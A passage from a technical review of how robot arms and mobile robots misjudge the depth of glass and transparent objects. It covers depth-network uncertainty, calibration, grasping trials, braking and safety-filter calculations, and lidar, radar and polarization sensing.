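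Gaussian likelihood did best on every dataset except the aerial images, and it added almost nothing to the running time. Landgraf and colleagues suggest that the large distances in the aerial images disrupted the Gaussian loss, which they had not adjusted for that dataset. With dropout, the model processes fewer than two images per second, which is too slow for many robots.

The results on HOPE are more worrying for robot arms. The networks trained on almost 50,000 synthetic images of household objects, then estimated depth in 457 real ones. A robot trained in simulation faces a similar change from synthetic to real images. Gaussian likelihood flagged only 60.8% of the wrong pixels, not much better than chance.

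Learned confidence did worse than chance on NYUv2, where it tended to assign lower uncertainty to wrong pixels than to correct ones. The implementation may be to blame, because similar losses produce a useful ranking in the networks that Deng and colleagues examined.

Even the best result on NYUv2 leaves room for a dangerous error. With Gaussian likelihood, 98.0% of the pixels in the more certain half were accurate, so 2% were wrong, or about 3,000 pixels in a 640 × 480 image. The score would be the same whether those pixels were scattered along the edges of furniture or formed a patch of glass 55 pixels wide and 55 high.

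### Comparing views as the robot moves

A moving robot sees the same surface many times, so it can check whether its depth estimates agree. *UfM\** (Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, 2026) uses this check to estimate uncertainty with only one run of the network per image. It divides each depth map into regions and represents each region as a 3D Gaussian, a blob with a position, size and orientation. Using the camera's known movement, it finds earlier blobs that should show the same region and measures how far they are from the new one. It can add this disagreement to the network's own uncertainty.

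They tested calibration rather than ranking. For each pixel, the program calculates the probability that the true depth is within 25% of the estimate. It groups pixels with similar probabilities and compares each group's average probability with the share of its pixels that are actually within 25%. If the network's average probability for a group is 90% but only 70% of the pixels qualify, the group's error is 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these errors, weighted by the number of pixels in each group.

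On 100 ScanNet videos, a network that predicted only aleatoric uncertainty had a calibration error of 24 points, and an ensemble of ten had 17. Adding disagreement between views to the single network reduced its calibration error to 13 points, and estimating uncertainty this way used about 3% of the energy the ensemble did. The method also worked on Depth Anything V2 without retraining, with a calibration error of 14 points.

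This method would probably miss a clean pane. Suppose the robot is 1.5 m from a pane and 4 m from the wall behind it, and the network outputs 4 m. The robot moves forward half a metre, and the network outputs 3.5 m. Both estimates put the surface at the same place in the room, so the disagreement is zero. If a reflection makes the network detect the pane in the second view, it outputs 1 m instead. The two estimated surfaces are then 2.5 m apart, and the method can raise the uncertainty.

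Sudhakar and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses consistently wrong predictions, and that disagreement can't exceed the spread of the predictions, however large the error. On outdoor videos where the network was almost always wrong, the uncertainty stayed comparatively low. A region the camera has seen only once has no disagreement, so the method adds no warning when a robot first turns to face a glass pane.

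Such a failure can also have little effect on the calibration score. If a glass pane covers 1% of the pixels and the network predicts a wrong depth with full confidence on all of them, the pane adds at most one percentage point to the calibration error.

### The calibration audit

In the most extensive test here, Deng and colleagues audited the confidence of seven released networks that reconstruct scenes from several images. They tested most networks' two outputs separately on 13 datasets, which gave 168 combinations of network, dataset and output, and compared about 28 billion pixels with reference geometry. They converted confidence to uncertainty with the formula that follows from the training loss, and didn't retrain the networks for the main test.

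The uncertainty estimates ranked pixels by error reasonably well. Within a single image, the median rank correlation between the two was 0.43, and 166 of the 168 settings passed the researchers' rather low threshold of 0.10. But in half the settings, the correlation was negative on more than 8% of the images, so the more confident pixels in those images tended to have larger errors.

The size of the uncertainty was much less reliable. In the median setting, errors were 2.4 times as large as the predicted uncertainty. The table shows how this ratio changed with confidence for the five networks trained on measured or synthetic geometry rather than another network's outputs. The last column gives the share of errors inside intervals that should contain 90% of them.

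| Network | Rank correlation within images | Error ÷ uncertainty, least confident pixels | Error ÷ uncertainty, most confident pixels | Errors inside 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 0.49 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 71% |
| MonST3R | 0.47 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 50% |
| MASt3R | 0.39 | 2.1 | 15.2 | 29% |
| CUT3R | 0.45 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 40% |
| St4RTrack | 0.31 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 40% |

All five were most overconfident where their reported uncertainty was lowest. If MASt3R reports an uncertainty of 1 cm for its most confident pixels, their mean error is about 15 cm. Across all settings, error grew roughly as uncertainty to the power 0.65, so a pixel with a tenth of the uncertainty still has about a quarter of the error.

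The researchers looked for a simple cause by dividing the datasets into indoor and outdoor, static and moving, or real and synthetic scenes, but these splits changed the ratio of error to uncertainty by a factor of at most 1.6. Unfamiliar scenes made a larger difference for some networks. St4RTrack's errors matched its uncertainty on scenes from its training data, with a ratio of 0.98, but on other scenes from the same datasets they were six times as large as its uncertainty implied.

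UniDepth-v2 predicts its error directly, and its uncertainty was 3 to 34 times too large. A robot that took these values literally might refuse to move through open space. *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT* (2026) had already tested VGGT, another network in the audit, on objects with accurately measured geometry. Deng and colleagues report that this test found VGGT's depth output overconfident, but its score was independent of scale, so it couldn't show how large the problem was.

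*Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (Srinivasan and Nordström, 2026) suggests that a model's confidence can rank its predictions acceptably overall but poorly among the confident ones. The study tested whether VGGT's confidence reveals errors in its estimated camera positions, using 903 difficult image pairs. Given one failed pair and one successful pair, confidence was lower for the failure 79.7% of the time. Among pairs in the same quarter of the confidence range, this fell to between 47% and 64%, where guessing would give 50%.

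A simple classifier trained on VGGT's internal activations did much better, scoring 93.5% overall and 90% on the more confident half of the pairs. The activations therefore contain information about the network's failures that its confidence output omits. However, the experiment was about camera positions, and training a classifier to detect errors on glass would need examples with known distances.

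### A correction for datasets but not for scenes

Deng and colleagues also tried to repair the uncertainty without changing the networks. Their best correction is

corrected uncertainty = A × (original uncertainty)ᵇ,

where A and b are constants for each network and dataset. The factor A corrects the overall size, and b corrects the growing overconfidence at higher confidence. The researchers fitted the constants to half of each dataset's scenes and tested them on the other half. The median mismatch between error and uncertainty fell from a factor of 2.4 to 1.11, and the 90% intervals contained 90.5% of the errors instead of 57%. With constants from the other datasets, the mismatch was still only 1.35.

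The correction usually failed for individual scenes. The 90% intervals contained between 85% and 95% of the errors in only about a third of them. An average over the dataset can hide this. If the intervals contain 99% of the errors in half the scenes and 81% in the other half, the average is 90%, but every scene is off by nine points.

At the same confidence, errors were larger in some scenes than in others, and the researchers found no way to predict this from the networks' outputs. When they chose a separate scale for each scene, about 87% of the scenes came within five points, but this required each scene's true geometry, which a robot in a new building doesn't have.

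The correction wouldn't solve the problem of the pane either. In the earlier example, the network places the pane 2.5 m too far away with an uncertainty of 5 cm. Multiplying the uncertainty by 2.4 gives 12 cm, and the error is still about 21 times as large. Multiplying by 15, as MASt3R's most confident pixels require, gives 75 cm, but then every correct pixel with the same confidence gets the same large uncertainty. The correction also preserves the order of the pixels, so the pane would still rank as more certain than a correctly measured wall that had a higher uncertainty before the correction.

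### Missing and false references on glass

All these comparisons depend on reference distances, which are least reliable on the surfaces this report covers. Deng and colleagues count only pixels with a valid reference, so their test skips any pixel where the sensor returned no distance. In the ten-pixel example, the pane caused the relative AUSE of 12 points. If the sensor returns no distance for the pane, the program leaves it out and the AUSE falls to zero.

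A false sensor reading has the same effect on the score. If the sensor measures the table behind the pane, the reference depth is 3 m, so the network's output of 3 m counts as correct and the AUSE is again zero. The network's low uncertainty on the pane then looks like an advantage.

This problem could affect the 91.2% result on NYUv2 in both training and testing. Landgraf and colleagues used the same dataset for both, and its Kinect measurements are unreliable on reflective surfaces. If the sensor repeatedly records the room behind a pane, the network is trained on the wrong distance and then tested against it. ScanNet also relies on an RGB-D camera, so the calibration results for UfM\* have a similar weakness.

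Deng and colleagues checked whether inaccurate reference depths could explain the overconfidence they found. A conservative allowance for measurement noise accounted for at most 12.7% of the failures, and DUSt3R was just as overconfident on synthetic scenes with exact geometry, so bad sensors are unlikely to explain their general finding. But ordinary noise is much smaller than the distance between a pane and the room behind it, and they didn't score glass separately, which requires data such as Booster or Mirror3D.

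## Experiments with robot arms

A robot arm often moves within centimetres of glass, so even a small depth error can cause a collision. The arm's motion planner uses the depth map to search for a path through free space, and its grasp planner uses the map to choose where to place the gripper. A false depth reading on a clear vessel can therefore cause errors in both the path and the grasp.

### A glass that reads as the table

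Suppose a clear glass 12 cm tall stands on a table. A depth camera looks straight down from 70 cm above the tabletop, so the rim is 58 cm from the camera. The depth map wrongly gives a distance of 70 cm across the whole glass, so the arm's map shows free space down to the tabletop.

The arm has to carry something across the table, and the planner proposes a path that keeps the lowest part of the gripper 8 cm above the surface. If the planner requires 5 cm of clearance, it accepts this path, because the nearest occupied point on its map is 8 cm away. The gripper then hits the glass 4 cm below the rim. With the correct depth, the planner would have raised the gripper to at least 17 cm or gone around the glass. A safety margin large enough to clear any unseen glass of this height would have to exceed 12 cm everywhere, and the arm could then no longer pick up anything low on the table.

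Wrong depth can also make the grasp planner send the gripper to the wrong place. In the picking system built for *ClearGrasp*, the robot moves the tip of its gripper to the 3D position of the pixel with the highest predicted chance of success. If that pixel shows the rim of the glass but has the depth of the table behind it, the target is 12 cm too low. If the camera looks down at 45 degrees, the target is also too far back. For a point 8 cm up the side of the glass, the gripper then goes to a point on the table 8 cm behind it, where there is nothing to grasp.

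*MIR-Depth* shows how common such readings are in TransCG, a dataset of transparent objects recorded with two models of RGB-D camera. On the transparent objects, 19% of the pixels had no depth value, and the other 81% had values with an average error of 3.2 cm. PSD, a general-purpose program for completing depth maps, changed none of these values by more than a millimetre because it treats existing readings as reliable. When the researchers planned grasps from the depth maps of PSD and two other methods, the gripper's predicted position overlapped the tabletop or missed the hollow of a container.

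MIR-Depth's own network did much better on TransCG, with an average error of 7 mm on transparent objects. On ClearPose, a dataset which it wasn't trained on, the average error was 12.2 cm, about the height of the glass in the example. An arm with a different camera, or in a different room, may therefore get less accurate depth estimates than the network produced on TransCG.

### Grasping with and without corrected depth

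The method in *ClearGrasp* first finds transparent objects in the colour image and deletes every depth reading on them, whether or not it looks plausible. It then rebuilds the missing surface from the object's predicted slope and edges. When the researchers left the original readings in place, the typical error (root mean square) rose from 3.8 to 5.4 cm.

ClearGrasp tested depth correction on a real robot picking from piles of three to five transparent objects. For each gripper, one grasping network learned from the camera's own depth and another from corrected depth, with 500 practice attempts each. Each network then made 50 test attempts. Correction raised the number of successful picks from 32 to 43 with a suction cup and from 6 to 36 with a two-finger gripper. The suction cup may have coped better with false depth because it can attach to the top of an object it touches on the way down,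 whereas two fingers have to close at the right height and position.

Another group repeated the comparison for *RFTrans* with a different grasp planner and ten glass objects. ClearGrasp succeeded in 35 of 48 attempts, close to its original result with the two-finger gripper, and RFTrans did better.

More recent trials support the same conclusion. *HDCNet* (2025) describes a network that completes depth maps before a standard grasp detector uses them. *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026) tests a similar correction with a multi-fingered hand, and *Robo3R* (2026) replaces the camera's depth with a network's 3D reconstruction of the scene.

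| Trial | Attempts per method | Success with the camera's depth | Success with corrected or reconstructed depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ClearGrasp*, suction cup | 50 | 64% | 86% |
| *ClearGrasp*, two fingers | 50 | 12% | 72% |
| *RFTrans*, glass objects | 48 | 35% | 83% |
| *HDCNet*, transparent and reflective objects | 45 | 16% | 76% |
| *Masked Depth Modeling*, transparent cup | 20 | 60% | 80% |
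| *Robo3R*, transparent or reflective objects | 16 | 44% | 63% |

Better depth helped in every row, but the smaller trials give only a rough idea of how much. In the Robo3R trial, three extra successes account for a difference of 19 percentage points. Some objects also remained difficult, which the averages don't show. HDCNet's robot picked up a reflective box in one of five attempts, both with and without the correction. In the Masked Depth Modeling trials, the hand couldn't grasp a clear storage box with the camera's depth, but succeeded half the time with corrected depth. The researchers describe the corrected depth of that box as plausible but occasionally inaccurate.

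### Choosing points and grasps by uncertainty

These systems give the planner a better depth map but don't show which parts may be wrong. In *UA-Depth*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) present a network that corrects an RGB-D camera's depth and predicts an uncertainty for each pixel, updating the two together. They tested the uncertainty estimates on datasets for two tasks, and then tested one of those tasks, grasping, on a physical arm.

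The first task was pose estimation, which means finding an object's position and orientation. The pose estimator works from a limited number of 3D points, so the researchers favoured points with low uncertainty. Their program rescales the uncertainty U within each image to get a confidence

C = 1 − (U − lowest U) / (highest U − lowest U),

and keeps each pixel with probability C. If the uncertainties in an image run from 0.1 to 0.5, a pixel with 0.2 gets a confidence of 0.75, so the program keeps it three times out of four. The most certain pixel in an image always gets a confidence of 1, even if the depth is wrong everywhere. If a glass reads as the table with low uncertainty, this rule keeps the false points.

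The pose test used HouseCat6D, a set of recorded images of household objects, and did not involve moving a robot arm. The table gives the accuracy, counting an estimate as correct if it falls within a certain distance and angle of the true pose.

| Depth and choice of points | Within 2 cm and 5° | Within 5 cm and 10° |
|---|---|---|
| Camera's depth, random points | 6.7% | 25.4% |
| Corrected depth, random points | 13.3% | 36.7% |
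| Corrected depth, points chosen by uncertainty | 14.3% | 39.7% |

Most of the gain came from correcting the depth. The further gain from using uncertainty is about as large as the variation between three training runs of the depth network, so it may be partly chance. The researchers also had to retrain the pose estimator. When they gave corrected depth to an estimator trained on the camera's depth, its score on a strict test of 3D overlap fell from 17.2% to 11.4%. A better depth map may therefore not improve software designed around the old one.

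For the grasping task, Cao and colleagues used AnyGrasp, a program that proposes grasps and scores them. They multiplied each score by the confidence at the centre of the grasp. A grasp with a score of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.5 drops to 0.45, which ranks it below a grasp with a score of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.9, whose result is 0.54.

They first tested this ranking on GraspNet-Trans, a dataset with simulated sensor depth. A geometric check showed that 56.0% of the ten highest-ranked grasps would collide with the object, the table or something nearby. Ranking by uncertainty reduced this to 53.9%, and averaging the uncertainty over the whole region around the gripper reduced it to 51.4%.

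Discarding uncertain points before planning raised the collision rate to 57.4% of the top ten grasps. The researchers suggest that uncertain pixels are concentrated at edges and thin parts, so removing them makes the object look smaller than it is. A planner that discards uncertain depth readings and treats the gap as free space can miss an obstacle.

The physical test used an AUBO-i5 arm with a RealSense camera on its gripper. The researchers built 20 cluttered scenes of five objects, many of them transparent or reflective, and recreated each arrangement as closely as possible for each method. They gave up on an object after three failed attempts. The totals below sum their records for each scene, and the last column averages the scenes' success rates.

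| Depth and ranking | Grasp attempts | Objects cleared | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera's depth | 178 | 88 of 100 | 54.4% |
| Corrected depth | 132 | 99 of 100 | 76.7% |
| Corrected depth, ranked by uncertainty | 136 | 92 of 98 | 70.3% |

Corrected depth raised the success rate by 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 to 32. Ranking by uncertainty lowered the rate by 6 points, but the interval runs from a loss of 15 to a gain of 3, so it is unclear whether ranking does harm. The result doesn't support the improvement seen in simulation. A surface with reliable depth can still be a bad place to hold an object. In one failure, the arm chose an unstable grasp on an off-centre part of an object made of several materials, where the uncertainty was lowest.

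These results are easy to misread because CR stands for collision rate in the simulated test but for completion rate, the share of objects cleared, in the test on the physical arm. The researchers didn't report how often the physical arm hit something.

### Grasp success and collisions

Grasping success rates are a poor measure of how often an arm hits things. Some grasps fail without any depth error, because smooth glass can slip out of a gripper, as *RFTrans* notes. An arm can also knock over one glass while picking up another, and the rules of Cao and colleagues still count the attempt as a success if the arm lifts the target and places it without dropping it.

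*ClearDepth* (2024), which presents a stereo method for transparent objects, links failed grasps to collisions. According to its analysis, the gripper can hit the object if the method misses a transparent region. If the method instead fills the region with scattered false points, the grasp planner can aim at one of them.

*TransGraspNet* (2026), a system for handling transparent laboratory vessels, reports 91 successes in 100 grasps. It also infers a lower risk of collision from its depth accuracy, as 91.5% of its estimates on a standard test were within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. That tolerance is too loose for the glass in the example. The camera records 70 cm for a rim at 58 cm, which is a factor of 1.21, so the reading that causes the collision would count as accurate.

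Two of the recent studies measured obstacle avoidance directly. In *Robo3R*, a motion planner called cuRobo had to steer an arm around obstacles. With ordinary objects, it succeeded in all five trials using either the camera's depth or the network's reconstruction. With transparent or reflective obstacles, it succeeded in two of five trials using the camera's depth and four of five using the reconstruction. The reconstruction did better, as expected, but the sample is very small. If both methods were equally good and had six successes between them, the reconstruction would still lead by two or more about a quarter of the time.

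*From Transparent Labware Segmentation to Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports that a real arm moving among laboratory glassware avoided collisions in 93.3% of trials, failing in about one in 15. The system outlines the vessels in images, estimates their centres from several views and represents them with conservative obstacle shapes. This collision result is more relevant to the example than a grasping score.

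### Touching, looking again, slowing down or leaving the object

A robot arm can respond to an unreliable depth estimate in several ways, but only if something flags the estimate. If the depth network's uncertainty stays low, a separate program that recognises glass in the colour image can still flag it.

A robot can touch the object before grasping it. *Where Shall I Touch?* (2022) describes a network that chooses places where a light poke should give a clear tactile reading without moving the object much. The robot uses the contact to correct its estimate of the object's shape and then plans a grasp. In real-robot trials, success rose from 38.9% with vision alone to 85.2%. On the glass in the example, a finger lowered gently would meet the rim 12 cm above the table, which contradicts the depth map.

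Touching the object before each grasp takes time but reduces the number of failed attempts. If each attempt is independent, vision alone needs an average of 1/0.389 = 2.6 attempts per success, while touching first needs 1/0.852 = 1.2. Touching before every attempt therefore saves time overall if a touch takes less than about 1.2 times as long as a grasp. Including the cost of broken glasses would favour touching even more.

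The arm can also move its camera to view the glass from other angles. Merging the depth maps won't help if they all show the depth of the table behind the glass, so the outline of the glass in the colour images is more useful. Suppose the camera looks down at 45 degrees from the left. The centre of the glass, 6 cm above the table, lines up with a point on the table 6 cm to its right. From the opposite side, it lines up with a point 6 cm to its left. The two lines of sight cross 6 cm above the table, so the outlines give the correct position of the glass even though both depth readings are wrong.

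*MG-Grasp* (2026) reconstructs scenes from four colour images without using a depth sensor. Its robot succeeded in 35 of 40 grasps in the main test. With transparent objects, it succeeded in only 11 of 20 grasps and cleared 11 of 15 objects, so using several views doesn't guarantee a good grasp on glass. There was no matching trial with a single view, so these figures don't show how much the extra images helped. If the camera is mounted on the arm, the arm has to make three additional movements per scene to capture four views.

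Slowing down makes an unexpected contact gentler, though it doesn't correct the depth estimate. Suppose an arm takes 0.05 seconds to detect contact and can brake at 5 m/s². At 0.5 m/s, it travels 2.5 cm before it starts to brake and another 2.5 cm before it stops, which is enough to knock over a glass. At 5 cm/s, it stops within 3 mm and has a hundredth of the kinetic energy. But crossing 40 cm of table then takes 8 seconds instead of 0.8, so it makes sense to slow down only near suspected glass.

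Refusing to grasp an object avoids failed grasps but also gives up successful ones, so it is much more attractive when the depth is poor. In the *ClearGrasp* trials with the two-finger gripper, refusing every transparent object would have avoided 44 failed attempts and lost 6 successful ones when the robot used the camera's own depth. With corrected depth, it would have avoided 14 failures and lost 36 successes.

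An arm that leaves the glass alone still has to move around it. A cautious planner could add a 5 cm margin around the 7 cm glass and treat the result as a solid cylinder 17 cm across. The cylinder covers about six times as much of the table as the glass, and the arm can't reach anything inside it.

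## Experiments with mobile robots

A wheeled robot can drive much faster than a robot arm moves near a table, and it may need a metre or more to stop. If it measures the distance to the room behind a pane of glass instead of to the pane, it may hit the pane before it starts braking.

### Braking for the wall behind the glass

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a pane at 2.24 m/s (5 miles per hour). Assume that it takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes steadily at 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is

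2.24 × 0.3 + 2.24² / (2 × 2) = 0.67 + 1.25 = about 1.93 m.

In this example, the pane stands 3 m in front of a wall, and the network outputs the distance to the wall with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The standard deviation can be this small because the training labels for such panes consistently gave the distance to the wall. The robot's software subtracts a safety margin from the predicted distance and starts to react when the result falls to 1.93 m. All these values are assumed, not measured on a particular robot.

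With a margin of three standard deviations, or 0.3 m, the robot reacts when the wall is 2.23 m away. But the glass pane is 3 m in front of the wall, so the robot hits it at full speed. The table shows the results for larger margins.

| Margin | Distance to the wall when the robot reacts | Distance to the pane at that moment | Speed on reaching the pane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 2.23 m | Already hit | 2.24 m/s |
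| 10 standard deviations | 2.93 m | Already hit | 2.24 m/s |
| 20 standard deviations | 3.93 m | 0.93 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 25 standard deviations | 4.43 m | 1.43 m | 1.4 m/s |
| 30 standard deviations | 4.93 m | 1.93 m | 0 |

Thirty standard deviations equal 3 m, the distance between the pane and the wall. If the wall were 6 m behind the pane, the robot would need a margin of sixty standard deviations. A 3 m margin would also make it stop 3 m short of every ordinary wall whose depth estimate had the same uncertainty, so it could hardly move around a small room.

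Driving slowly doesn't prevent the collision either. At 0.5 m/s, the robot needs only 21 cm to stop, and with a margin of three standard deviations it reacts when the wall behind the pane is 51 cm away. It still hits the pane before braking, although with only 5% of the kinetic energy it had at the higher speed.

### Safety filters that assume a bounded error

Some robots pass every command through a safety filter, which changes the command if it could lead to a collision. One kind of filter uses a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter limits how quickly h can fall as it gets close to zero. For a robot that can change speed instantly and must stay 0.5 m from obstacles, a simple version is

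h = distance − 0.5 m, with speed ≤ h per second.

At 2 m from an obstacle, the filter allows 1.5 m/s. At 0.5 m, it allows no forward movement.

This calculation depends on an accurate distance. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend such filters to robots whose learned perception makes errors. They use their measurement-robust functions to choose safe commands and to work out how much error a robot can tolerate, and they tested the approach on a simulated Segway. In the simple example, if the distance is never wrong by more than ε, the filter can subtract ε before it calculates the speed:

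speed ≤ (measured distance − ε − 0.5 m) per second.

Suppose the engineers set ε to three standard deviations, or 0.3 m. The measured distance is still 3 m when the robot touches the pane, so the filter allows 3 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 2.2 m/s, and the robot from the braking example would barely have slowed down.

The safety proof is still correct, but it assumes an error of at most ε. On the pane, the error is 3 m, ten times that limit, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Setting ε to 3 m would restore the guarantee for this pane, but the filter would then stop the robot 3.5 m from every wall.

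Finding the right ε by experiment is difficult because the reference sensor may also measure the wall behind the pane, in which case the engineers choose an ε that is much too small. The robot needs some other evidence that the glass is there.

### Bright laser reflections

A lidar, which measures distances with a scanning laser, can provide such evidence. Most of its light passes through a clear pane, but a beam that strikes the glass head-on reflects straight back to the sensor. The lidar therefore records a bright spot at the nearest point of the pane, and the brightness falls off quickly on either side.

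Wang and Wang used this pattern in *Detecting glass in simultaneous localisation and mapping* (2017). They added glass detection to a mapping program and ran it on a PR2 robot in two office buildings. According to Xataka, it found about 95% of the glass panels with no false detections. The experiment measured how completely the robot mapped the glass, not whether it avoided a pane on first approach.

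In *TOPGN*, Weerakoon, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues (2024) tested the second task. They mounted a 16-channel lidar on a small Turtlebot 2 robot, about 0.5 m above the floor. Their method sorts the reflections into three height bands: below the lidar, level with it and above it. A person or a wall reflects light in all three bands. A pane of glass reflects strongly only in the middle band, where the beams hit it head-on.

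The bright spot shows where the nearest point of the glass is, but not how far the pane extends. The program therefore draws a line through the spot, at right angles to the beam, and extends it by the robot's radius on both sides. The planner treats the area beyond this line as blocked. The program updates the line about 46 times a second on a laptop processor.

The researchers drove the robot through five scenes, ten times per method in each. A trial succeeded if the robot reached its goal without hitting anything or freezing (halting or moving back and forth indefinitely). The table gives the successes out of ten. TransLab and GDNet are networks that detect glass in colour images, and Glass-SLAM is the 2017 method.

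| Scene | Ordinary laser scans | TransLab | GDNet | Glass-SLAM | TOPGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One open and one closed glass door, strong backlight | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Shiny surfaces and several bright lights | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Outdoors in low light | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Curved acrylic sheet | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Mirrors and clear plastic sheets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total out of 50 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 11 | 41 |

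TOPGN did much better than the alternatives, but it still failed in nine of the 50 trials. In the first scene, the robot sometimes hit something in the narrow passage and sometimes froze because the line drawn for the closed door also blocked the open one. The success rate counts both as failures, so it doesn't give the number of collisions.

Glass-SLAM labelled 97.6% of the points on the researchers' test maps correctly, but the robot using it succeeded in only 11 of 50 trials. A good detection score can therefore be a poor guide to how well a robot drives. Weerakoon and colleagues blame the failures on the three to four seconds Glass-SLAM takes to update its map. In three seconds, the robot in the braking example would travel 6.7 m, more than three times its stopping distance.

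TOPGN searches for glass only within about 2.5 m, so the robot in the braking example would have about 0.6 m, or a quarter of a second, to detect the pane before it had to start reacting. Lidars can also miss obstacles closer than 1.5 m, so a robot switched on beside a pane may get no warning. If the glass leans, the bright reflection may fall outside the middle band, and Weerakoon and colleagues show a strongly tilted pane that TOPGN missed.

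They also present a proof that a path that crosses none of the lines avoids every nearby transparent obstacle. The proof assumes that the surfaces are smooth and that the nearest point of each one gives a detectable reflection. Like the bounded-error filter's guarantee, this one does not hold when an assumption fails, as happens on the tilted pane.

### Rebuilding the glass in the map

Software can also correct the depth map without another sensor. Zheng and colleagues take the shape of the pane from a monocular network such as Depth Anything 3 and the scale from an RGB-D camera.

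To keep false readings on the glass from distorting the scale, the program divides the image into patches and repeatedly picks a few random pixels from each. Each time, it calculates a scale and a shift from these pixels, applies them to the whole image, and adds up the differences from the camera's readings. It keeps the scale and shift with the smallest total. If correct readings cover most of the image, the program usually chooses a pair that fits them, even though that pair disagrees with the camera on the glass.

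To test the method, Zheng and colleagues built GlassRecon, a set of 917 indoor images. For each pane, people marked at least three points on a surface in the same plane, such as the window frame. A program fitted a plane through these points and used it as the true position of the glass. The researchers then grouped 316 hard images, in which the camera's average error over the whole image exceeded 3%.

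| Method | Average relative error, easy images | Average relative error, hard images |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything 3, one fit to all readings | 6.1% | 32.3% |
| Depth Anything 3, fit from patches | 5.5% | 17.2% |
| Depth Anything V2, fit from patches | 10.0% | 26.9% |
| UniDepth-v2, depth in metres | 20.4% | 49.6% |
| PriorDA, which refines the camera's depth | 3.7% | 38.7% |

The patches nearly halved the error of Depth Anything 3 on the hard images. They reduced the error of Depth Anything V2 only from 27.2% to 26.9%, so the choice of network matters at least as much as the fit. The correction can also make a good depth map worse. The camera's own error is at most 3% on each easy image, while the average error after correction is 5.5%. But this comparison favours the camera, because the reference uses the camera's own readings everywhere except on the glass.

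The method fails when the network outputs the depth of the room behind the pane, because no scale and shift can put the glass in the right place without misplacing the rest of the room. If the camera also measures the back wall, the fit looks excellent and provides no basis for rejecting it.

Zheng and colleagues recorded the lobbies of two campus buildings with an iPhone 17 Pro and built 3D maps of them. In one lobby, a planner using the phone's original depth drew a path through the glass doors, and with the corrected depth it drew a path around them. The test shows that better depth can change a robot's planned route. No robot drove either path, so the study measured depth error and planned routes but not collisions.

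### Radar and ultrasound

Radar doesn't depend on visible light, and glass reflects it more strongly. Grover, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *GlassFormer*, use a radar at 60.5 GHz, where the relative permittivity ε of glass is about 6 to 8. For a wave that arrives head-on, the front surface reflects the share

((√ε − 1) / (√ε + 1))²,

which is 18 to 23%. The same formula gives about 4% for visible light, for which √ε is about 1.5.

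The radar measures echo strength at 200 distances within a 40-degree cone but produces no image. The program takes the distance of the strongest echo and compares it with the depth map from a RealSense camera. It marks a pixel as possible glass if the camera returned no depth there, or a depth clearly greater than the radar's. If the radar detects something at 2 m and the camera measures 5 m, the pixel may show a room behind a pane. The comparison can therefore reveal false depth readings as well as missing ones.

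It can also produce false positives. If a chair 2 m away gives the strongest echo, the open floor beside it at 5 m meets the same condition. The researchers therefore pass the marked area to a network, GlassFormer, which combines it with the colour image and learns how much weight to give that area.

The researchers' test measures segmentation, or how well the network marks the pixels that show glass. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the network's marking and the correct one overlap, divided by the total area that either covers. A perfect marking scores 1. They collected 1,800 frames of doors, windows, glass walls and mirrors.

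| Method | IoU in good light | IoU in low light |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and depth comparison alone | 0.469 | 0.541 |
| SegFormer, colour images only | 0.880 | 0.491 |
| GlassFormer, colour images and radar | 0.882 | 0.590 |

The radar helped considerably in the dark but added almost nothing in good light. Even with its help, the network still missed or wrongly marked large areas in the dark, where the IoU was 0.59. The depth camera limits the range to about 6 m, which would be enough for the robot in the braking example. GlassFormer processes 70 images a second on a laptop's graphics chip, which should also be fast enough. But Grover and colleagues didn't measure the error in the distance to the glass or drive a robot towards it.

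Ultrasonic sensors measure distance by timing an echo, and glass reflects almost all of the sound that hits it. An echo from a pane 2 m away returns after about 12 milliseconds. The sensor can therefore confirm an obstacle that is invisible to a camera, but its resolution is too coarse to show the outline. A smooth pane at an angle can also reflect the sound away from the sensor.

Grover and colleagues describe a small drone by Hopkins and colleagues (2025) that combines ultrasound with a time-of-flight camera. It maps transparent obstacles in real time on an ordinary processor, but only over a narrow range of angles. The mapping result doesn't include a collision rate.

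The range a sensor needs for collision avoidance depends on the robot's speed. The robot in the braking example needs 1.93 m to stop from 2.24 m/s but only 21 cm from 0.5 m/s. Weerakoon and colleagues consider ultrasonic sensors too short in range for collision avoidance, but a sensor that is useless at full speed could still protect a slow robot.

### Polarized light

Light that reflects from glass at an angle tends to oscillate more in one direction than in others, and a polarization camera measures this. In *Robust Depth Enhancement via Polarization Prompt Fusion Tuning*, Ikemura, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to use images from a polarization camera to correct the depth measurements of several kinds of sensor.

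Rajyaguru, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PolarDepth*, instead estimate depth with one polarization camera. From each exposure they produce an ordinary colour image and a second image that encodes the polarization in three channels, so that an existing depth network can process it. Another part of the system combines the two depth estimates pixel by pixel. It relies more on colour for matt surfaces and more on polarization for reflective ones. (A separate method, also called *PolarDepth*, estimates the depth of transparent objects.)

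Rajyaguru and colleagues report better depth estimates than with colour alone in real and synthetic glass-walled corridors. They also report better visual odometry, the estimation of a camera's movement from its images. As Xataka points out, these experiments don't show that the method prevents collisions.

A robot driving directly towards a glass door would probably be a difficult case for such a test. Reflection at a right angle doesn't polarize light, so the polarization cue would be weakest at the centre of the robot's path and stronger towards the sides. A laser, by contrast, works best head-on, where its reflection is brightest.

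### Does raw depth help to find glass?

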